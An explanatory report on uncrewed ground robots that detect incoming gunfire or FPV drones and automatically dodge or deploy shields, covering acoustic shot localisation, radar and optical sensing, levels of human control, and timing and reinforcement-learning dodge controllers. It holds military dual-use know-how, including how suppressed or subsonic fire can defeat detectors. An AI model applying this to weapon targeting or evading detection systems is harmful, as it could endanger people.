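# Ground robots that react automatically to incoming fire: evasion, shielding people, and the risks

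## What does it mean for a robot to react to fire by itself?

A ground robot is an uncrewed machine that moves over land on wheels, tracks or legs. Armies call those that are vehicles unmanned ground vehicles (UGVs). In Ukraine, UGVs carry supplies to forward positions and bring back the wounded, and a human operator usually controls them over a radio or satellite link. An automatic reaction is a movement or shield deployment that a ground robot starts by itself when its sensors indicate an attack.

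*Autonomous Vehicle Protective Subsystem Prototype for the Warfighter*, written by eight University of Colorado engineering students for the US Army Research Office, describes a robot vehicle that follows an infantry squad on patrol. When someone fires at the squad, the robot detects the shot, turns to face the direction of fire and swings out armour panels. Two or three soldiers then take cover behind the panels and shoot back. The students built a half-scale model that reacts to a coloured object in front of a webcam, so it demonstrates the sequence of actions but not the recognition of real gunfire.

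US Army researchers had imagined something similar years before. Gibson (2014), in *Army scientists forecast future warrior needs*, described a squad whose aerial robots find the enemy and pass the location to a ground robot, which opens a shield around the soldiers. Shawn Walsh, who led a manufacturing technology team at the Army Research Laboratory, called the capability "purely conceptual" and placed it 10 to 20 years away. *RASP*, a set of slides by Baechle, Walsh and Bartus from the same laboratory, presented armour on a trailer and on a small robot, but people deployed the trailer's armour by remote control, and the robot was not autonomous either.

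### Why automate, and why hesitate

The clearest reasons for wanting automation come from Ukraine, where ground robots face first-person-view (FPV) drones, small attack drones that a pilot steers using the drone's camera. In October 2026, an FPV drone flew at a robot of Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade. The operator put the robot into a skid and the drone flew past, the news site Censor.NET reported in *UGV operator from 25th Brigade evades Russian FPV drone attack*. In *UGV operator of "Asgard" crew dodged Russian FPV drone*, the same site described an operator who moved a supply robot out of a drone's path at the last moment and then finished the delivery. Both accounts rely on footage from the units themselves. They show that a ground robot can dodge a drone, but not how often this works.

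In both cases a human operator reacted, but operators are poorly placed to react quickly. According to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinský robot uhnul ruskému FPV dronu smykem na hlíně* (2026), an unsigned article on a Czech portal, the operator works from a narrow camera picture that arrives late, and often sees the attacker only as a fast-growing dot. If the signal drops, the robot stops obeying. Noone (2026), in *These terrifying robots could be the future of war*, adds that an enemy can easily jam conventional radio links, and that the Ukrainians' longer-lasting connections depend on Starlink satellite terminals. A robot that computed its reaction on board would need neither the video feed nor the link. As of October 2026, though, public sources described no system that dodges FPV drones by itself in combat, according to Centrum.cz. Terrain is one obstacle. Noone notes that even drones with the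 latest machine vision struggle to cross the churned ground between the lines, and a robot that swerves without a human driver has to cope with the same ground at higher speed.

The reason to hesitate is that, in the opening scene, the soldiers whom the armour should protect are standing right next to a heavy machine that turns without warning. In *Building an Autonomous Army of Protection*, an article in the magazine of the military electronics association AFCEA, Walsh said that some soldiers might not "even want this thing around", and that the laboratory would have to ask them what kind of protection they wanted and where.

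### From sensor to motion

An automatic reaction runs through four steps: detect, locate, decide, move. Each one hands the next a smaller and more definite piece of information.

Detection turns raw sensor data, such as sound, light, heat or camera frames, into a short message that an attack has begun, with a time and ideally a measure of confidence. Location adds a direction and sometimes a distance or, for a drone or a thrown object, a track through the air. The decision step combines this with the robot's other information, including where people and obstacles are and which reactions its operator has allowed. It then issues one command, which may well be to do nothing. The movement step turns the command into wheel speeds, joint forces or the travel of an armour panel, and also determines when the motion ends.

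The student prototype from Colorado is simple enough to show how each step leads to the next. A program continuously checks the webcam image for a particular group of colours. When they appear, it finds the centre of the object, calculates how far to turn, and drives a motor by that amount. The side panels then open, followed by the lower ones. The only decision is a fixed rule to turn and deploy the panels if the colours are present. The students' battlefield scene adds a step in which "the alert is confirmed" before the vehicle turns. They don't specify whether a person or a second sensor should confirm it, though the choice makes a great difference.

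Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work in nearly the same way, into four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The first two do not exactly match detecting and locating, since recognising a bang as a shot already takes some analysis. In their model, a designer can automate each function to a different extent. A detector that shows a soldier the direction of a shot automates only the first two. The Army laboratory's trailer automated only the last, with a person doing everything before it. Baechle and colleagues suggested pairing the trailer with a shot sensor, so that the whole sequence, from detecting the shot to deploying the armour, would be automatic.

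An error in one step affects the later ones because each step normally treats the previous step's output as true. If the detector mistakes a slammed hatch for a shot, the robot can turn into a group of people who had no reason to expect it, even if every later step works correctly. If the detection is right but the direction is wrong, the armour can open towards an empty field while the soldiers gather on its exposed side. Even a correct bearing, if measured relative to the vehicle, becomes wrong as soon as the vehicle turns, unless the software corrects for the turn. Designers can reduce these risks by passing the uncertainty along with the estimate. Given a message equivalent to "probably a shot, somewhere on the left", the decision step can choose a reaction that still helps if the angle is off, or wait.

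Delay is also a source of error, and it accumulates. In *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion* (2026), engineers threw boxes at a robot with wheels on its legs, poked at it with sticks and kicked at it. The robot avoided 71 per cent of 75 attempts. Some failures came from the last step, where the wheels and joints reached their limits or a safety rule on posture restricted the robot's movement. Others came from lag in the external motion-capture system that measured the position and speed of both the robot and the object.

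This arrangement is common in dodging research. The experiments in *Humanoid Dodgeball* (2026), in which a two-legged robot steps and ducks away from balls, also relied on motion capture, and the paper lists onboard perception as future work. *REBot* (2025), which uses a four-legged robot, assumes that the obstacle's position is known. These studies show what the second half of the chain can do when something else handles the first half, which a robot in a field would have to handle itself.

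### False alarms, missed attacks, base rate and time budget

A false alarm is a report of an attack when there was none, or when the event did not threaten the people or the robot. For example, it is a false alarm if a detector correctly recognises the squad's own rifle fire as gunfire but the robot treats the shots as incoming.

A missed attack is a real attack that the sensors fail to detect. Setting a given detector to respond to fainter signs reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and a stricter setting does the reverse. A better sensor can reduce both errors, but someone still has to choose the setting.

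How much false alarms matter depends on the base rate, which is how often real attacks occur while the system is switched on. If a robot spends weeks on quiet roads, its detector picks up a huge number of harmless noises and hardly any attacks, so most of its alarms may be false even if it does well on a test range. Under daily fire, a much larger share of the same detector's alarms would be real.

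The time budget is the time between the first detectable sign of an attack and the moment of impact. All four steps have to fit inside it, along with any pause for human approval. An approaching drone may be detectable for some seconds. With a rifle shot, the first sign may be the bullet's arrival, which leaves no time to react to that bullet, so the reaction can only help against later ones. In the Colorado scene, for example, the armour goes up after the first shot to protect soldiers whom that shot did not hit.

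### What the robot can do

The possible reactions differ in what the robot has to know before it can carry them out, and in whom they help.

| Reaction | What the robot must know | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | That an attack has begun | People close to the robot, who no longer have to watch its movement |
| Dodge | The attacker's or projectile's path and the time left | The robot and its load |
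| Drive to cover | The direction of the attack and a drivable route to cover | The robot and its load, including a casualty on board |
| Deploy armour | The direction of the attack and free space for the panels | People already behind the robot |
| Move in front of a person | The direction of the attack, the person's position and a clear path between | That person |
| Stop the projectile or fire back | The exact position of the projectile or attacker, and what lies around and behind it | The robot and people near it |

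Stopping requires the least sensing but gives little protection, since a stationary robot is an easy target. Dodging and driving to cover are evasive movements, which protect the robot itself. They can leave people worse off, for instance if the robot drives away from a soldier who was walking beside it for shelter.

Deploying armour and moving in front of a person are forms of shielding, in which the robot puts itself or its armour between an attacker and a person. This means deliberately moving into the line of fire or staying there. The Colorado students also described a second scene, in which a soldier lies wounded in the open, someone reports the casualty, and the vehicle drives between the casualty and the enemy position so that a medic can get there. The vehicle must know where both the enemy and the casualty are, while dodging requires only one location, and it has to drive towards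 a person who cannot move out of the way.

The last row of the table covers two kinds of force: stopping the incoming weapon and firing back at the attacker. An active protection system is a vehicle defence that detects an incoming rocket or missile and automatically fires something to stop it. UA.News' *Ukrainian ground robot Droid shot down a Russian FPV drone* describes a rougher version of the same idea. If the report is accurate, a robot with a machine gun and automatic tracking shot the drone down in the air. For firing back, The Engineer's *Sentri acts on brain’s impulses* describes the Gunslinger, a robotic truck for the US Marine Corps that could identify gunshots and return fire.

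Using force raises different questions from moving, because the robot must establish what is at the place where the sound or flash came from. If a car backfires, turning a shield towards it is a nuisance and may endanger anyone beside the robot, but shooting at it may kill the driver. Movement can also injure people, but it doesn't require anyone to select a target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes the same distinction. This directive covers systems that apply force, lethal or not, and excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to a robot that only drives and shields. The Pentagon has a separate safety guide for unmanned systems, announced in *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition*.

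### Who gives the order

A soldier can also call a robot over. In the University of Colorado's *Team 13*, another student team added voice and visual commands to a robot that takes up a defensive position and deploys shields. A robot that moves on a soldier's command is following an order. Its reaction becomes automatic when a sensor report can start the movement, though a human can still keep varying degrees of control.

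Under the tightest control, a human approves each reaction. For example, the robot reports a shot from the left, proposes to turn and deploy, and waits for approval. In supervised operation, the robot reacts by itself while a human watches and can stop it. Under the loosest control, the human only switches the mode on beforehand, and the robot reacts by itself to any incoming fire until someone switches it off.

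These three degrees resemble the Pentagon's categories for weapons, which the directive calls semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the semi-autonomous category to what academics call a human "in the loop", and the operator-supervised one to a human "on the loop". The categories fit a shielding robot only loosely, because they depend on who selects the target and a shield has no target. According to the article, the degree of control depends on policy as well as technology. For example, the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril, can reportedly complete a whole mission by itself, but in practice the operator still makes the final decision on whether to attack. A shielding robot could likewise run under any of the three arrangements with the same hardware.

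The chosen level of human control may not hold in practice if the robot reacts too fast. If a dodge takes half a second, a supervisor with a stop button can't intervene in time, so the robot is in effect acting unsupervised. Slow-moving panels leave a real chance to intervene. Losing the radio link can also change the level of control. A robot that needs a remote operator's approval will then not react at all, while a supervised one will keep reacting with nobody able to stop it remotely, unless its designers have made it freeze when the link fails.

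Whoever is in charge has to know which arrangement is in force. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, requires an automated system to keep its user informed of its operating mode, intent and function. When a robot works with a squad, it is not obvious who the user is. The operator may be far away at a screen, while the soldiers beside the vehicle are the ones in its way when it turns, so they need to know before the first shot whether the automatic mode is on.

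## How does a robot detect that it is under attack?

A robot that reacts automatically to gunfire usually relies on a shot detector, a sensor system that recognises gunfire by sound, light or heat and estimates its direction. Most shot detectors use microphones, which need neither daylight nor a clear view of the gun.

### The two sounds of a bullet

A rifle shot makes two sounds. The muzzle blast is the bang of hot gas leaving the barrel. It spreads from the gun in all directions at the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second in mild weather. The shock wave is a sharp crack that the bullet produces along its path for as long as it flies faster than sound. It forms a cone with the bullet at its tip, like the bow wave of a boat.

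A rifle bullet travels faster than sound, so a microphone near the target picks up the crack of its shock wave before the bang of the muzzle blast. *Denoising by neural network for muzzle blast detection* (Pujol, Bevillacqua and colleagues, 2025) explains how the French company Acoem uses both sounds in its shot detectors. The crack is much stronger, at over a hundred pascals against about a dozen for the bang, and lasts only a few milliseconds. Acoem's software detects the shot from the crack, then looks for the bang to locate the shooter.

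It needs the bang because the crack comes from a point along the bullet's path, not from the gun. When a bullet travelling at 800 metres per second narrowly misses, the shape of its shock-wave cone makes the crack seem to come from about 65 degrees away from the shooter, so a robot that turned its armour towards the crack would protect the wrong side.

Neither the bullet's crack nor the gun's bang gives warning of a rifle bullet. A bullet averaging 800 metres per second covers 150 metres in 0.19 seconds. Its crack reaches a microphone beside the target at about the same moment, and the bang follows a quarter of a second later. Bullets slower than sound make no crack, and their bang arrives first, but only by about a fiftieth of a second for a bullet travelling 50 metres at 300 metres per second.

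### Finding the direction

Sound from the left reaches the left microphone of a pair before the right one. For a distant source, the difference in arrival time gives the angle:

sin θ = c × Δt / d

Here θ is the angle between the source and straight ahead, c is the speed of sound, Δt is the difference in arrival time and d is the distance between the microphones. Suppose the microphones are 0.5 metres apart and the left one picks up the bang 0.73 milliseconds before the right one. Sound travels 0.25 metres in that time, which is half the spacing. Sin θ is therefore 0.5, so the source lies 30 degrees to the left.

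One pair of microphones cannot distinguish front from back, because a source at the matching angle behind the robot produces the same time difference. A third microphone, placed off the line through the first two, resolves this. Microphones at different heights also allow the robot to estimate the source's elevation.

Software finds the time difference by sliding one recording along the other until they match best. The precision of this measurement depends partly on how often the system samples the sound. *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization* (Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini, 2026) describes a detector for catching poachers that samples 48,000 times a second, so sound travels about 7 millimetres between samples. With the half-metre pair above, an error of one sample shifts the estimated direction by less than one degree for a source straight ahead,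 but by about four degrees or more for a source 80 degrees to the side. Designers therefore point pairs of microphones in several directions, so that at least one pair roughly faces the source.

### Estimating the range

The gap between crack and bang grows with distance, because the bang falls further behind the bullet. If the bullet passes very close to the microphones, the distance to the shooter is

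R = T × c × v / (v − c)

where T is the gap between the two sounds and v is the bullet's average speed. A gap of 0.25 seconds and a speed of 800 metres per second give 150 metres.

The robot has to assume a bullet speed, which depends on the weapon and the ammunition. If the bullet actually averaged 700 metres per second, the same gap would mean 168 metres. The miss distance matters even more. Pujol and colleagues illustrate a shot from 150 metres that passes 20 metres from the microphones. For a bullet travelling at 800 metres per second, the time the crack takes to cross those 20 metres shortens the gap to about 0.20 seconds, and the simple formula gives only about 120 metres. A real detector therefore has to estimate the miss distance as well.

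Recordings from several places reduce the need for such guesses. *Technical Report of the Video Event Reconstruction and Analysis (VERA) System* (2019) applies the same physics to videos of shootings. Each video gives an area where the shooter may have stood, and the shooter's most likely position is where the areas overlap. A lone robot records from only one place, but two robots a good distance apart can each measure the direction to the shooter and find where the lines cross.

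### Flash, heat and radar

Light from the muzzle flash reaches a sensor almost instantly. In the 150-metre example, an infrared or optical sensor could report the direction of the gun about 0.19 seconds before the bullet arrives, less processing time. The flash alone doesn't show where the bullet is going. The sensor needs a line of sight to the gun or to a surface that reflects the flash, and a flash suppressor weakens the signal.

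If the robot also records the bang, it can calculate the range from the delay after the flash without assuming anything about the bullet, although the result comes only after impact. A delay of 0.44 seconds, multiplied by the speed of sound (343 metres per second), gives a range of about 150 metres.

Some infrared sensors detect the bullet itself, which is hot from friction with the air. Rockets and missiles are easier to detect because their burning motors are visible for at least part of the flight. Engineering News' *CSIR displays new combined missile and gunshot warning system* describes an optical sensor from South Africa's research council, the CSIR, that detects gunshots and approaching missiles and reports where they came from.

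Radar also detects the projectile rather than the gun. CSIR's *A radar system to alert helicopters to small-arms attacks* describes four radars around a helicopter, each covering a quarter of the surroundings, that pick out bullets by their speed and distance. In flight trials, the system detected bullets passing within 50 metres. A bullet at 800 metres per second crosses that distance in 0.06 seconds, so radar can only just report it before impact. Working out where the bullet came from takes longer, because the software has to extend the measured path backwards. The manufacturer IDS advertises a gunshot radar that fits on a UGV and locates the source in under three seconds.

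Radar is useful against slow bullets because it doesn't depend on the crack of a supersonic bullet. Shephard Media's *Sensis next generation small scale counter-fire radar* reports equal performance in live-fire trials for bullets above and below the speed of sound, though this is the manufacturer's account. But radar transmits a signal, so an enemy with a suitable receiver can find the robot.

### Boomerang and FireFLY

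The best-known military shot detector, Boomerang, dates from the Iraq War. In 2003, American troops in noisy vehicles often didn't know someone was shooting at them until a bullet hit one of them. The US defence research agency DARPA wanted a quick remedy, and BBN Technologies built the first prototype in 65 days. Seven microphones on a mast picked up the bullet's shock wave and the muzzle blast, and a loudspeaker inside the vehicle announced the direction, for instance "Shot, 6 o'clock". In 2008 the US Army ordered 8,131 systems.

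DARPA had asked for a detector that could give the shooter's direction to within 15 degrees, no more than one second after the shot, for bullets passing 1 to 30 metres away. It had to work on a vehicle moving at up to about 100 kilometres per hour. At 150 metres, an error of 15 degrees misplaces the shooter by about 40 metres. That was accurate enough for a crew who would then look for the shooter themselves, but it is coarse for a robot that positions armour by itself.

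FireFLY, from the American companies Invariant and Hyperion, combined microphones with optical sensors. It could distinguish small arms from heavy machine guns, rockets and mortars. Each sensor cost about $45,000, which was cheap by military standards. Huntsville Business Journal (2022) dates its first deployment, in Afghanistan, to 2011, while other accounts give May 2012.

By 2001 engineers had tested shot detectors on small robots, using microphone arrays and software that recognised the muzzle blast and was designed to filter out wind, generators and the robot's own noise. *Collaborative robot sniper detection demonstration in an urban environment* (Martin and Young, 2004) describes how the Army Research Laboratory linked robots, soldiers and ground sensors in one network. The network was meant to tell soldiers more about their surroundings, and the soldiers decided what to do.

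### Detecting FPV drones

An FPV drone flies far more slowly than a bullet, so all the usual sensors can detect it before impact. They differ in how early they detect it and how much information they give about its path.

A camera gives a precise direction. Vision Systems Design's *Teledyne FLIR OEM Launches Prism Counter-UAS Software* describes a typical sequence: software looks for moving spots, identifies them with image recognition, and follows each one from frame to frame. A single camera doesn't measure distance, but the growth of the image indicates how soon an approaching drone will arrive. If the drone flies straight at the camera at a steady speed and its image doubles in width within one second, one more second remains. Finding the drone early enough is difficult because it looks so small at a distance. In a picture 640 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a drone 30 centimetres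 across fills only about two pixels at 100 metres.

Microphones pick up a drone's motors and propellers even when a tree line hides it. DSIAC's *What is an acoustic drone detection system?* (2025), from a US defence information centre, explains that these systems can estimate a drone's type and location. But sound takes 0.3 seconds to travel 100 metres, and a drone flying at 30 metres per second moves about 9 metres in that time. This delay hardly changes the estimated direction of a drone flying straight at the robot, but the estimate for one crossing in front at that distance is about five degrees off.

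Radio receivers detect the drone's video signal or its control link, possibly before the drone comes into view. A single receiver can at best give a direction, and it detects nothing if the pilot steers through an optical fibre. Radar measures distance, speed and direction together, but has difficulty detecting a small object flying low among trees and buildings. Squarehead Technology's *Drone Detection* and General Atomics' *Aerial Threat Detection and C-UAS* both use these weaknesses to argue for microphones. Both companies sell acoustic systems, and neither claim is a measured comparison.

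Armies have begun to test sensors that detect drones on ground robots. In October 2026, the US Army tested FireAnt, a small four-wheeled robot, in Morocco. The robot carried six sensors on sloping rails and slid them onto the ground, Trevithick (2026) reports in *FireAnt Mini Uncrewed Ground Vehicles Deploy Drone Detection Sensors*. He suggests that they may detect radio signals or sound. The Army has disclosed neither the technology nor the range, according to Indian Defense News' *FireAnt Robot Lays Ground Sensor Network To Spot Incoming Enemy Drones* (2026). Another FireAnt carries FireFLY microphones on its body. Blevins reports in *Huntsville company demonstrates system that can hear, track and defeat enemy drones* that FireFLY now detects drones as well as gunfire.

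Two companies in Britain mounted passive sensors, which listen or watch without transmitting, on autonomous ground robots to track approaching threats, according to *L3Harris, ARX UK test passive counter-drone tech on autonomous UGVs* (Hill, 2026). All these projects are meant to warn people or direct other weapons, not to move the robot out of the way.

### What recent tests measured

Recent studies report direction errors well below Boomerang's 15 degrees, but under easier conditions. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) used a real ground robot, but with speech instead of gunfire (*Sound Source Localization for Human-Robot Interaction in Outdoor Environments*). De Witt and Nel (2025) simulated bullets flying past simple radars on a helicopter (*Shooter bearing estimation for airborne hostile fire indication*).

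| Study | Test conditions | Direction error | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Fixed microphones; a loudspeaker playing recorded shots | Below 2.5° after calibration, 3–9° before, at about 35 m | Recognised 113 of 138 shots; 45 ms of computing per second of audio |
| Liu and colleagues | 16 microphones on a parked robot; recorded speech from 3–10 m | 0.5–3.2° on average with noise removal, 26–82° without | Just under 2 s to separate speech from noise |
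| De Witt and Nel | Simulated AK-47 and AR-15 bullets | Below 4° for misses under 20 m, below 15° up to 40 m | None on delay or detection rate |
| Pujol and colleagues | Recorded shots mixed with vehicle noise | Not measured | Detected 75% of muzzle blasts with a noise filter, 30% without, when the blast was slightly weaker than the noise |

The low errors on the ground robot don't apply to gunfire. Liu and colleagues removed the noise by comparing the robot's recording with a clean copy from a microphone close to the speaker's mouth, and no such copy exists for an enemy's rifle. Without the clean copy, many of their estimates clustered in one direction, probably because an air-conditioning vent was running there. A gunshot is much louder than speech and should be easier to separate from the sound of a vent, but the result shows that steady noise can cause large errors.

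Wang and colleagues played recordings of real gunfire through a loudspeaker, which reproduces the muzzle blast but not the shock wave of a passing bullet. Their figure of 45 milliseconds covers only the recognition software, which works on three-second stretches of sound, so it is not the full delay between a shot and an alarm. Finding the direction took about another 9 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and sending the result by radio would add more.

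The most accurate distance estimates come from widely spaced sensors. Wang and colleagues put microphone units at the four corners of the test area and located the loudspeaker with an average error below 6.5 metres over 25,000 square metres, and below 15 metres over about 49,000. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021), by researchers who worked for ShotSpotter, analysed live shots in Pittsburgh. The company's system located 96 per cent of them to within 15 metres when at least six sensors contributed. A single robot doesn't have widely spaced sensors and must estimate distance from the time between crack and bang, or between flash and bang, so it can't count on the same accuracy.

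### On a moving robot

According to Pujol and colleagues, the bullet's crack remains easy to detect over the engine noise of a military vehicle, but the gun's bang often disappears in it. Without the bang, the robot could detect that a bullet had passed but could not locate the shooter.

Their remedy is a small neural network that filters out vehicle noise before the sound reaches the blast detector. The team trained it on 800 recorded shots mixed with recordings of one vehicle at one speed. When the blast was only a tenth as strong as the noise, the filter raised the detection rate from 25 to 42 per cent. In quieter conditions it sometimes removed real blasts, so the team suggests running the detector on the filtered and unfiltered sound in parallel. A robot with different motors would probably need its own training recordings. According to UNITED24 Media, the maker of an interceptor drone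 uses 16 microphones to separate a target's sound from the noise of the interceptor's motors and the wind. Sensors that a robot drops on the ground, as FireAnt does, avoid its motor noise.

Vibration and tilt move the microphones. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, uneven ground and small compass errors were enough to cause the direction errors of 3 to 9 degrees. The team corrected them by playing a sound from a known position after installation. A driving robot tilts differently at every bump, so it would have to measure its own orientation continuously. It would also have to account for turning, because at 90 degrees per second it rotates by about 22 degrees in the quarter of a second between crack and bang.

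Between buildings, echoes can arrive from the wrong direction and may be stronger than the direct sound. In one 60-second recording with 32 sounds, an older method produced up to three false detections per sound because of echoes. Wang and colleagues' method produced one false detection in total, but they warn that direction finding may still fail when strong reflections dominate. *Accurate and Robust Localization Techniques for Wireless Sensor Networks* (2018) lists echoes as a weakness of Boomerang and recommends spreading sensors over a wider area, so that echoes from one wall are less likely to cause errors at every sensor.

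A suppressor on the gun muffles the bang but not the crack of a fast bullet, so the detector can still detect the shot but may be unable to locate the shooter. Slow ammunition makes a bang but no crack, so a system like Acoem's, which is triggered by the crack, may not react at all. If a suppressed gun fires a slow bullet, the detector can miss the shot entirely, and radar or an optical sensor may then be the only way to detect it.

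Friendly fire is hard to distinguish from enemy fire because the squad's own rifles make the same sounds much closer to the microphones. The order of the sounds sometimes helps. When a soldier fires from beside the robot, the rifle produces a loud bang, and the crack moves away with the bullet. But if the soldier stands behind the robot and fires past it, the robot records a crack and then a bang, just as it would for an enemy shot. To recognize that shot as friendly, the robot needs to know where the soldiers are and compare their positions with the direction of the bang.

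Recognising the weapon is a less reliable way to tell friend from enemy. Gurny and Quinn (2026), in *Certus Caliber Classification Gunshot Dataset (C3GD)*, trained software that correctly identified the calibre in 96 to 98 per cent of test recordings, all made on open ground without vehicle noise or city echoes. Maher (2025), in *Directionality of firearm muzzle blast sounds*, warns that the sound of one gun can differ more between the front and the side than the sounds of two types of gun differ at the same angle. Both sides may also use the same calibre.

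### Who was the target?

Even if a robot locates a shot perfectly, it can't determine from the location alone whom the shooter was aiming at. Microphones can pick up the crack of a bullet that passes 50 metres away or more, and the CSIR's radar covers a similar distance. An area that size may contain the robot, a whole squad and several civilians. The robot can try to estimate the bullet's path, but an error of 2.5 degrees at 150 metres shifts the estimate by 6.5 metres, which may be more than the distance between two soldiers. The shooter may also have missed the intended target.

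A robot also can't tell early on whether a drone is targeting it or a person nearby. Seen from a drone 100 metres away, a robot and a person standing three metres beside it are less than two degrees apart, and the pilot can switch targets in the last second. A robot that only dodges can treat any drone on a near-collision course as a threat to itself, but one that shields people must choose whom to protect before its sensors can show who the target is.

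Combining sensors helps more with finding and tracking drones than with detecting that the robot is under attack. In the system that Unmanned Airspace describes, FireFLY's microphones detect a drone's sound from any direction and point a camera towards it. The camera then finds the drone in the picture and tracks it more precisely. L3Harris claims that its Drone Guardian software, which merges radar, radio, camera and sound data, also reduces nuisance alerts.

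How much a second sensor helps depends on how the robot combines the two signals. Suppose microphones and a flash sensor each detect 80 per cent of shots, and their failures are unrelated. A robot that reacts to either one misses 4 per cent of attacks. If it waits until both detect a shot, it reacts to fewer harmless events but misses 36 per cent of attacks. In practice the failures are often related, since a wall that hides the flash also muffles the bang. Waiting for both sensors also delays the reaction. At 150 metres, the bang that would confirm a flash arrives a quarter of a second after the bullet.

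## Can a robot get out of the way in time?

A robot escapes an attack if it can move far enough before the bullet or drone arrives. Starting from rest with a steady acceleration a, it covers in time t the distance

d = ½ × a × t²

A robot accelerating from a standstill at 3 metres per second squared needs about 0.82 seconds to move one metre. It covers most of that distance towards the end, when it is moving fastest, so if it starts 0.2 seconds late, it is still 43 centimetres short when the 0.82 seconds are up.

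Small, agile robots accelerate at about this rate. *Unleashing the Agility of Wheeled-Legged Robots for High-Dynamic Reflexive Obstacle Evasion* presents AWARE, a controller for a robot with wheels on its legs. In simulation, the robot's acceleration at the start of a dodge averaged 4.13 metres per second squared when it rolled and 2.78 when it stepped. At those rates, the first metre takes 0.70 or 0.85 seconds. On slippery ground, friction limits acceleration however strong the motors are. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the lowest value in AWARE's training, the limit on level ground is about 2.9 metres per second squared.

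### A rifle shot from 300 metres

Suppose someone fires at a robot from 300 metres, the bullet averages 700 metres per second, and the robot accelerates at 3 metres per second squared. Assume for now that computing takes no time.

| Time after the shot | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The muzzle flash reaches any sensor with a clear view of the gun |
| 0.43 s | The bullet arrives, and with it the crack of its shock wave |
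| 0.82 s | A robot that started at the flash has moved one metre |
| 0.87 s | The bang of the muzzle blast arrives |
| 1.25 s | A robot that started at the crack has moved one metre |
| 1.69 s | A robot that started at the bang has moved one metre |

Only the flash reaches the robot before the bullet does. A robot that reacted to the flash instantly would have moved 28 centimetres when the bullet arrived. A robot one metre wide would have to move 50 centimetres to avoid a bullet aimed at its middle. Allowing 0.2 seconds for the sensor, the computer and the motors reduces the movement to 8 centimetres. With that delay, the shooter would have to be about 540 metres away for the robot to move 50 centimetres in time. The robot would also have to move at every flash without knowing where the bullet was going.

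In practice, then, the robot can react only to later shots, and it may not manage even that if the shooter fires a burst. An automatic rifle with a rate of 600 rounds a minute fires three bullets in 0.2 seconds, and the last of them arrives at 0.63 seconds, before the bang reaches the robot. The robot has a better chance against single aimed shots. If it starts moving at the bang, it will be at least a metre from where it stood before any bullet fired more than about 1.3 seconds after the first can arrive.

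By then the shooter can see the robot moving and aim ahead of it. A robot driving at 2 metres per second covers 86 centimetres during the bullet's flight, which the shooter has to allow for. Braking or speeding up during that flight puts the robot no more than 28 centimetres from where it would otherwise have been. Moving makes the robot harder to hit, but it stays in danger as long as the shooter can see it.

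### A drone 100 metres away

A drone flying at 25 metres per second takes four seconds to cover 100 metres, more than nine times as long as the bullet takes to arrive. The robot gets all four seconds only if its sensors detect the drone at 100 metres, where it spans only about two pixels in the earlier camera example. At 25 metres the drone spans about seven pixels, but it is only one second away.

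Suppose the robot detects the drone at 100 metres and spends one second confirming the track and starting its motors. In the remaining three seconds, a robot with a top speed of 3 metres per second can travel 7.5 metres. That would be plenty if the drone flew in a straight line, but its pilot can follow the robot. A drone that can accelerate sideways at 20 metres per second squared shifts its path by a metre in about a third of a second, so if the robot sets off three seconds before impact, the pilot has time to correct course.

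Starting late works better, but only up to a point. If the robot starts 0.82 seconds before impact and the pilot needs 0.3 seconds to see the movement and respond, the robot moves just 14 centimetres before the pilot reacts. The remaining half second is enough for the drone to shift by more than two metres, so on these figures an alert pilot still hits the robot. A successful dodge depends on the pilot noticing late, overcorrecting, or flying too close to the ground to turn sharply.

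Many ground robots also can't move sideways, because they run on tracks or fixed wheels. If the drone comes from straight ahead, driving forwards or backwards keeps the robot in its path. Turning 90 degrees at 90 degrees per second takes a full second before the robot can start driving out of the way.

### How a robot learns to dodge

An engineer could give a tracked vehicle a fixed rule such as "reverse at full power". A legged robot has to coordinate a dozen or more joints without falling over, which is hard to write down as rules, so recent dodging robots rely on reinforcement learning. A neural network that turns sensor readings into movements is trained in a simulator, where it receives points for good results and penalties for bad ones, and is gradually adjusted to score higher.

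The network receives the robot's joint angles and speeds, the tilt and rotation of its trunk, and the network's own previous command. It also receives the object's position, speed and size in *REBot*, but only the object's position in *Humanoid Dodgeball*. *Humanoid Dodgeball* adds a record of the last 20 steps, from which the network can infer the object's speed. The network outputs a target angle for every joint, and simple motor controllers drive the joints towards those angles. In *PAC-MAN* (Yang, Li and Ames, 2026), where a two-legged robot also dodges balls, this happens 50 times a second.

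The reward tells the program what counts as a good dodge. In *REBot*, one part of it is

−exp(−(d − r))

where d is the distance in metres from the object's centre to a box drawn around the robot, and r is the object's radius. The penalty is 1 when the object touches the box and falls to 0.37 when there is a metre between them. Contact costs another point. Further terms discourage wasted energy and sudden changes of force at the feet. The team also rewarded variety, because without it the program tended to settle on one move, such as always jumping backwards, whatever the object did.

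*Humanoid Dodgeball* builds the time budget into the reward. For each part of the body, the software predicts when the ball will come closest and how much farther away that part has to be by then. It then calculates the acceleration this requires:

required acceleration = 2 × δ / τ²

Here δ is the distance the part still has to move and τ is the time left. The formula is the one from the start of the section, solved for acceleration. An arm that has to move 25 centimetres in half a second needs an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The higher the required acceleration, the larger the program's reward for moving that part out of the way. The penalty for moving the whole body in the wrong direction is five times the reward for moving it in the right direction.

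The robot also has to stay upright after it dodges the ball. Yang and colleagues give a penalty of 200 for a fall, while most other rewards are about one per step. *Humanoid Dodgeball* rewards the robot for keeping its "capture point" between its feet. This is the spot where the robot would have to step to come to rest. When the team removed this reward, the simulated robot fell more often. Both projects also used recordings of people dodging. A second network compares the robot's movements with the recordings, and the robot earns extra points when the two look alike. This discourages contortions that work only in a simulator.

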